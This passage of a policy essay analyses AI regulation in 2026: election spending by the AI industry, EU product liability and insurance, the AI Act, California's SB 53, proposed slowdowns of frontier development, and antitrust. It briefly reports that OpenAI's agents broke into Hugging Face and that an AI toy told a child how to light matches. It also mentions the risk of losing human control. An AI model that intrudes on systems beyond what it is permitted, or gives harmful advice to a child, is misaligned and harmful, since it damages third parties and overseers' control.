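Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and presented the industry's support as a reason to vote against her. AI alone doesn't explain her defeat. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress that night, and that groups promoting AI had given more to Republicans ($18.5 million) than to Democrats ($11 million).

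Election results may also be the wrong measure. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of Leading the Future's general-election money went to candidates who were going to win anyway, though it may have made them more receptive to the group afterwards. The attack on Bores may also have discouraged other state legislators from writing AI bills, which would be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never written.

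### One rulebook or fifty

In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. The next month, the super PAC Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

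Application firms have their own reason to want a single national law. Engine told Wiener that start-ups find national standards clearer and easier to follow than several sets of rules. If the firm with the $20 subscription needed $3,000 of legal advice for each state, selling in all fifty would cost it $150,000, more than it makes in a year.

That is a good argument about laws that regulate products, such as toys or hiring software, but a weaker one about a law like SB 1047, which would have placed its main duties on a few model makers with large legal departments. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* proposed testing OpenAI's sincerity by asking whether it would support the same bill as a federal law.

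Opponents of regulation aren't the only ones who support overriding state laws. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would override some of them, and that Anthropic promised to change the wording after safety advocates objected.

### The public, and the people who build the models

Polls show that most people are worried about AI. Transformer cited polling in which 77 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, although answers about an unfamiliar bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of Americans had fears and concerns about AI's growth.

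Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This partly supports Olson's theory, even though a large public beat a small industry. A data centre brings noise and higher demand for electricity to one place, so the people nearby have a lot to lose and can easily organise. The risk of a biological attack isn't concentrated in one place like this. Voting against a data centre is also different from voting for safety tests.

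The theory is less good at explaining the behavior of people inside the industry. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development when necessary. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if their employers slowed down. A model maker may prefer common limits to racing its competitors, but that doesn't explain why an individual engineer would sign.

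### What Anthropic tells investors about politics

Anthropic writes in its prospectus, in a passage Lansing quotes, that it has argued for rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and expects to keep doing so. A rule might have this effect if it didn't cover foreign or open-weight developers, but wouldn't if it bound every company equally. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

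According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also warned of political backlash, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It listed disputes already under way, including the Pentagon case and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It didn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

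Anthropic said regulators had used its own disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If that is right, a model maker that says little about its risks faces less scrutiny, and others will learn to disclose less.

The filing can't show how much any of this has cost Anthropic, and a reputation for caution also attracts some customers and recruits. But few companies would choose a dispute with their own government as a way to market themselves, so these disputes make it harder to believe that Anthropic's support for regulation is only for show.

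### Did dependence change any decision?

SB 1047 is the strongest candidate for a limit that business opposition helped defeat. The legislature passed the bill despite letters from businesses opposing it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, so any influence they had on the outcome was through him. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in risky settings. Engine had made a similar argument in August. Newsom may have got the idea from the bill's opponents or reached it himself, and several of California's Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto the bill.

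Even if lobbying did persuade him, businesses' dependence on frontier models may not have played a part. Google and Meta would have opposed the bill even if no other business had used their models. At most, the start-ups' signatures made the opposition look less like a few rich companies defending themselves.

The industry would have wanted the smaller penalty in SB 53, but legislators who had just seen one bill fail had their own reasons to write a milder one. Leading the Future spent tens of millions of dollars but had not won the national rulebook it wanted by the end of the elections. Sam Altman, whose colleague was among its largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The record shows that investors and model makers tried hard to prevent limits and that some application firms joined them, but not that businesses' reliance on the models decided any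 of these outcomes.

Dependence seems to have mattered more when the government was itself the customer, since the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to stop using Claude.

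## Which rules could bring private incentives into line with collective safety?

A founder who earns $100,000 from a launch and bears 15 cents of its $150,000 harm has no financial reason to hold back. The law can create one by making the founder pay for the harm afterwards. It can also require precautions before the launch, which works better when the founder couldn't afford to pay or when nobody could trace the harm to its source. Neither approach does much about the race between model makers, because a company that slows down alone may lose sales to the others. A tax on automation wouldn't help with accidents, because the number of tokens a product uses is a poor guide to its danger.

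### Who can an injured person sue?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The new directive covers software and, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

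Suppose a talking toy bear that runs on an AI model tells a child how to light matches, and the child suffers burns. The family can sue the toy company, and probably the model maker too. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the supplier of a defective component and the manufacturer of the finished product are each liable for the whole loss, and that the claimant can choose between them. It is unclear whether the fault lies in the model or in what the toy company did with it. If the toy company had substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the fault, the company might be liable alone.

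If a model maker can be sued for injuries caused by its customers' products, it has a reason to check what they sell. A small toy company may have too little money to pay for a serious injury, so an injured child's family will prefer to sue the model maker, which can pay. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear only after a consumer group published its tests of the toy. If OpenAI also expected to pay for burns caused by such toys, it would have more reason to run these tests itself.

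Contracts can move the final bill from one company to another. The model maker's terms might require the toy company to reimburse it for whatever the family wins. But no contract can reduce what the family is owed (Product Law Perspective, 2026), and the promise to reimburse is worth little if the toy company goes bankrupt. The directive gives very small software companies some help. A large manufacturer that builds a freelancer's tool into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from the freelancer.

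A company that fails to provide security updates after a sale may be liable for a defect, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product, and can't share that liability with the software's developers.

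The directive's main weakness is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but businesses can't claim at all. The supplier whose confidential prices leak from a contract-review application is a business, so it would have to rely on other laws. So would the people whose email addresses Moltbook exposed, because a leak isn't an injury and doesn't destroy anything. Someone who loses money to a fake bank website still has to find the fraudster. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

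In the United States, most claims of this kind depend on state law, and some AI companies would like Congress to limit what states can do. Dario Amodei opposes using AI legislation to weaken liability. He wrote that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage and supports it. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability can't ensure safety by itself.

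### The last $9 billion of a $10 billion accident

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. The table compares what everyone stands to lose with what the firm's owners stand to lose.

| | Everyone | The firm's owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Average loss per year | $100 million | $10 million |
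| Yearly saving from halving the chance of the accident | $50 million | $5 million |
| Yearly saving from limiting the accident to $2 billion | $80 million | $0 |

If either safeguard costs $30 million a year, it is well worth having, but the owners won't pay for it. The incentive is weakest for the safeguard in the bottom row. A $2 billion accident ruins the firm just as a $10 billion one does, so the owners gain nothing from reducing the damage. Even if a court would award the victims all $10 billion, the last $9 billion gives the firm no further reason to take precautions.

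The big model makers are much harder to bankrupt. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash in late October, so it could pay a $10 billion claim and keep operating. Holding it jointly liable with its customers would therefore close much of this gap for accidents of that size, provided the model was at fault. The damage from an engineered pandemic would still exceed what Anthropic could pay, and liability would not work at all after a disaster that left no functioning courts.

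The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example, the owners avoid paying an average of $90 million a year. Suppose the same carelessness also causes one minor accident a year, costing $1 million. If the court added $90 million to what the firm owed for that accident, the firm would pay the full average cost of its carelessness, and a $30 million safeguard that halved both risks would pay for itself.

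But the court would have to know whether the chance of the big accident was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss, and these would be 90 times that loss.

### Can insurers do the regulating?

Compulsory insurance would cover the $9 billion that liability misses. If the law made the $1 billion firm insure against the full cost of the accident, an insurer would have to charge it at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by about $50 million, so the firm would save money by spending $30 million on it. The insurer would also want to inspect the firm's testing before setting a price. Car owners and nuclear plants face similar requirements, but neither the EU directive nor California's SB 53 imposes one on AI companies.

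For ordinary losses, American insurers can now use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for these insurers, introduced the clauses in January 2026. A freelancer who has carried the same policy for years may have lost protection at the last renewal without noticing. But a few companies have begun to sell cover designed for AI. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes.

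Insurers can cope with large losses if the losses don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 application firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 in about 95 percent of years, so the insurer needs about $120 million to cover them. If all the claims would come from a single fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs about 80 times as much in reserve.

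Nolan reported a warning to Anthropic's investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and there is reason to take it seriously. Nuclear power had the same problem. American law deals with it by requiring each reactor's owner to buy a fixed amount of insurance, making all the owners contribute after a larger accident, and capping their total liability. A similar pool of model makers would give each one a reason to watch the others' safety, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. But the public would bear any losses above the cap, and with so few model makers the pool would be small.

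### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

Rules that apply before an accident don't depend on anyone's ability to pay. The EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The table gives the current position, mostly from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

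| What the company does | Main duties | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training material | August 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Makes one of the most advanced models | Also reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control | August 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Builds a chatbot or image generator | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and put machine-readable marks in generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for marks in systems already on sale) |
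| Publishes deepfakes or uses AI to read people's emotions | Tell the people affected | August 2, 2026 |
| Builds or uses AI for hiring, education or border control | Manage risks, keep records and have a person oversee the system | December 2, 2027 |
| Builds AI into regulated products such as lifts or toys | Similar to the row above | August 2, 2028 |

A firm that modifies a model can legally become a model maker. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original, and the firm then has a model maker's duties for the part it changed. An application firm that trains a model on a few thousand contracts uses far less than that, but a company like Cursor, which trained an open-weight model much further to make its own, might cross the threshold.

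The Act also helps application firms learn about the models they build on. A firm can complain to the EU's AI Office if a model maker fails to supply the documentation it owes. The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model, order changes, have the model withdrawn from the market, and fine the maker up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

Those fines are large enough to matter. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. Based on its sales in the first nine months of 2026 alone, the limit for next year is already about $1 billion.

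It is less certain that the AI Office can catch firms that break the rules. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. National authorities will enforce the Act against most application firms, but by March only eight of the 27 EU countries had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact.

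The delays also leave children's toys uncovered for a long time. Even if the rules for AI in regulated products turn out to cover talking bears like Kumma, they start almost three years after PIRG published its tests of the toy. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the amendments for a different reason, arguing that the rules for high-risk systems demand too much of businesses and that postponing them doesn't fix this.

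The rules for model makers came first. This is reassuring in one respect, because a weak minimum standard can backfire when it applies only to application firms.

### A narrower law in California

SB 53 requires much less than the EU Act, and of far fewer companies. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers. It places no duties on a business that only rents a model, and developers don't need official approval before releasing one.

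Publishing a plan puts pressure on a company through embarrassment, lawsuits and customers' attention, so its effect depends on somebody reading it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic took in every eight minutes during the third quarter. A company that wanted to hide an incident would worry more about a whistleblower than about the fine.

The state can enforce SB 53 with fewer people than a fuller law would need, because officials can easily tell whether a company has published a plan. Judging whether the plan is any good takes expertise that the EU is trying to build with 36 people.

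### Supervising suppliers that banks can't do without

None of these laws deals directly with an outage that stops thousands of businesses at once, and a single firm gains little by choosing a different supplier. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU have therefore gained powers over the suppliers.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the three European financial authorities list the technology companies on which banks and insurers depend heavily. They can inspect a listed company, recommend changes, and fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide sales for every day it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

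A bank that rents Claude through Amazon therefore relies on two suppliers, Amazon, which is supervised, and Anthropic, which is not. If the fault is in the model, Amazon cannot provide the service even if its data centres are running. Google is a partial exception because it sells its own frontier models through its cloud business. The authorities revise the list of supervised suppliers each year, taking into account how many financial firms use a supplier and how hard it is to replace, so a model maker could easily qualify as banks come to rely on it.

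Britain's version has moved more slowly. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and detailed rules for them took effect in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government hadn't named any. The Bank of England was still pressing for progress in July 2026.

Naming a model maker would let supervisors ask questions that individual customers can't, such as how many banks would lose their fraud checks at the same time and whether the backup is in the same data centre. But the powers cover only finance, so they wouldn't apply to an outage at the translators' hospitals or to a model that helps someone plan an attack while running normally. Supervision might also make a large supplier look officially safe and so attract more customers to it.

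### Slowing everyone at the same time

Model makers have less reason to rush if their competitors have to slow down too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked for the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but not for an immediate slowdown, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By the following day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

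According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the recent attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training.

Amodei went further in September, calling in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow down now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public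 was unacceptable.

Amodei's proposal includes a speed limit meant to stop models from building their own successors without human understanding. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later models. Every company would face the same wait, so none would fall behind by being careful.

None of this is law. By August, the United States had a voluntary arrangement between the government and the leading companies, but the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and may be more willing to legislate, but the White House could be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges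 Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks it would achieve rather little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can do all the work of AI research as well as the best people, and AI that can do nearly all office work.

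| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone waits 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also put off one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. All these figures come from a forecasting model with wide margins of error. The 60-to-90-day estimate also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

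A two-month wait is useful if evaluators find a serious fault in that time. But Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland and colleagues think it will take many years to learn how to control AI that is smarter than people. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If they are right, a domestic waiting period can't be enough on its own, however well it works.

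Other critics distrust the company proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks why the industry should police itself. This is a good reason for Congress not to copy Anthropic's draft, but a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would most hurt whichever company had the strongest new model.

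If new frontier models came out less often, application firms would have more reason to test their products, because they would have to repeat the tests less often and the products would stay competitive for longer. The founder with the $20 subscription did better by launching without testing when the profit would last only nine months, but on the same figures testing pays once the profit lasts longer than 19 months. A two-month delay wouldn't extend the profit that far, but a slowdown lasting years might.

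### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies this distinction to a scheme in which a developer would stop work on a model that failed a safety test, and its competitors would stop work on similar models.

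If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and so no offence. Obeying a law that orders them to stop is also legal. A contract to stop together is much riskier, because a court could see it as a plain agreement to limit output. The companies could also all hire the same outside auditor and promise to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. Felstead thinks this might still count as limiting output, but that the companies could cite the auditor's independence to argue that a court should weigh the benefits.

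In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint concerns harm to paying subscribers. The consumers want three times their losses and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

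*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The court will have to decide whether talks and matching public statements amount to an agreement. Even if the companies win, their lawyers will probably advise them to say less to one another while the case is pending.

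AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). But earlier in the year, senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

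There is reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI companies, because an agreement to release models less often would let them spend less on training and keep prices up for application firms. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a group of competition experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

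Companies can learn from guidance what the government will do, but consumers and competitors can still sue, as Felstead notes and the September lawsuit shows. Felstead would prefer Congress to make two narrow changes. One would let companies freely share information about dangerous models, as a 2015 law already allows for cybersecurity threats. The other would extend an existing law on joint research to make courts weigh the benefits of a pause that is temporary, open to review, and tied to a specific danger.

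For an industry-wide slowdown, a law that orders every company to wait is safer for the companies than an agreement among them, and harder for them to abuse. They don't need to make an agreement that they could also use to raise prices, and a company that would rather race can't opt out.

### Which harm each instrument reaches

Several of these rules make up for one another's weaknesses. Insurance can pay for accidents that would bankrupt a small firm, and duties that apply before a model's release can reduce risks that no insurer could cover. The right-hand column shows where people would remain unprotected if a government relied on only one rule.

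| Instrument | Harm it reaches | Harm it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU product liability | Injuries and damaged property that a person can trace to a defective product | Fraud, most data leaks, losses to businesses, and anything beyond what the companies own |
| Insurance, if compulsory | Accidents too large for one firm but small enough for insurers | Catastrophes, and faults that strike thousands of policyholders at once |
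| EU AI Act | Hidden use of AI, and dangers that model makers can find and reduce | Ordinary insecure apps, and high-risk uses until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Secrecy about catastrophic risks at the largest developers | Everything that application firms do |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | Outages and security failures that would disrupt finance | Other industries, and misuse of a model that is working normally |
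| A waiting period for all model makers | Rushed use of new models to build stronger ones | Developers outside the law's reach, and harm from models already on sale |
| Changes to competition law | Dangers that competitors could reduce by sharing information or pausing together | Companies that don't want to cooperate |
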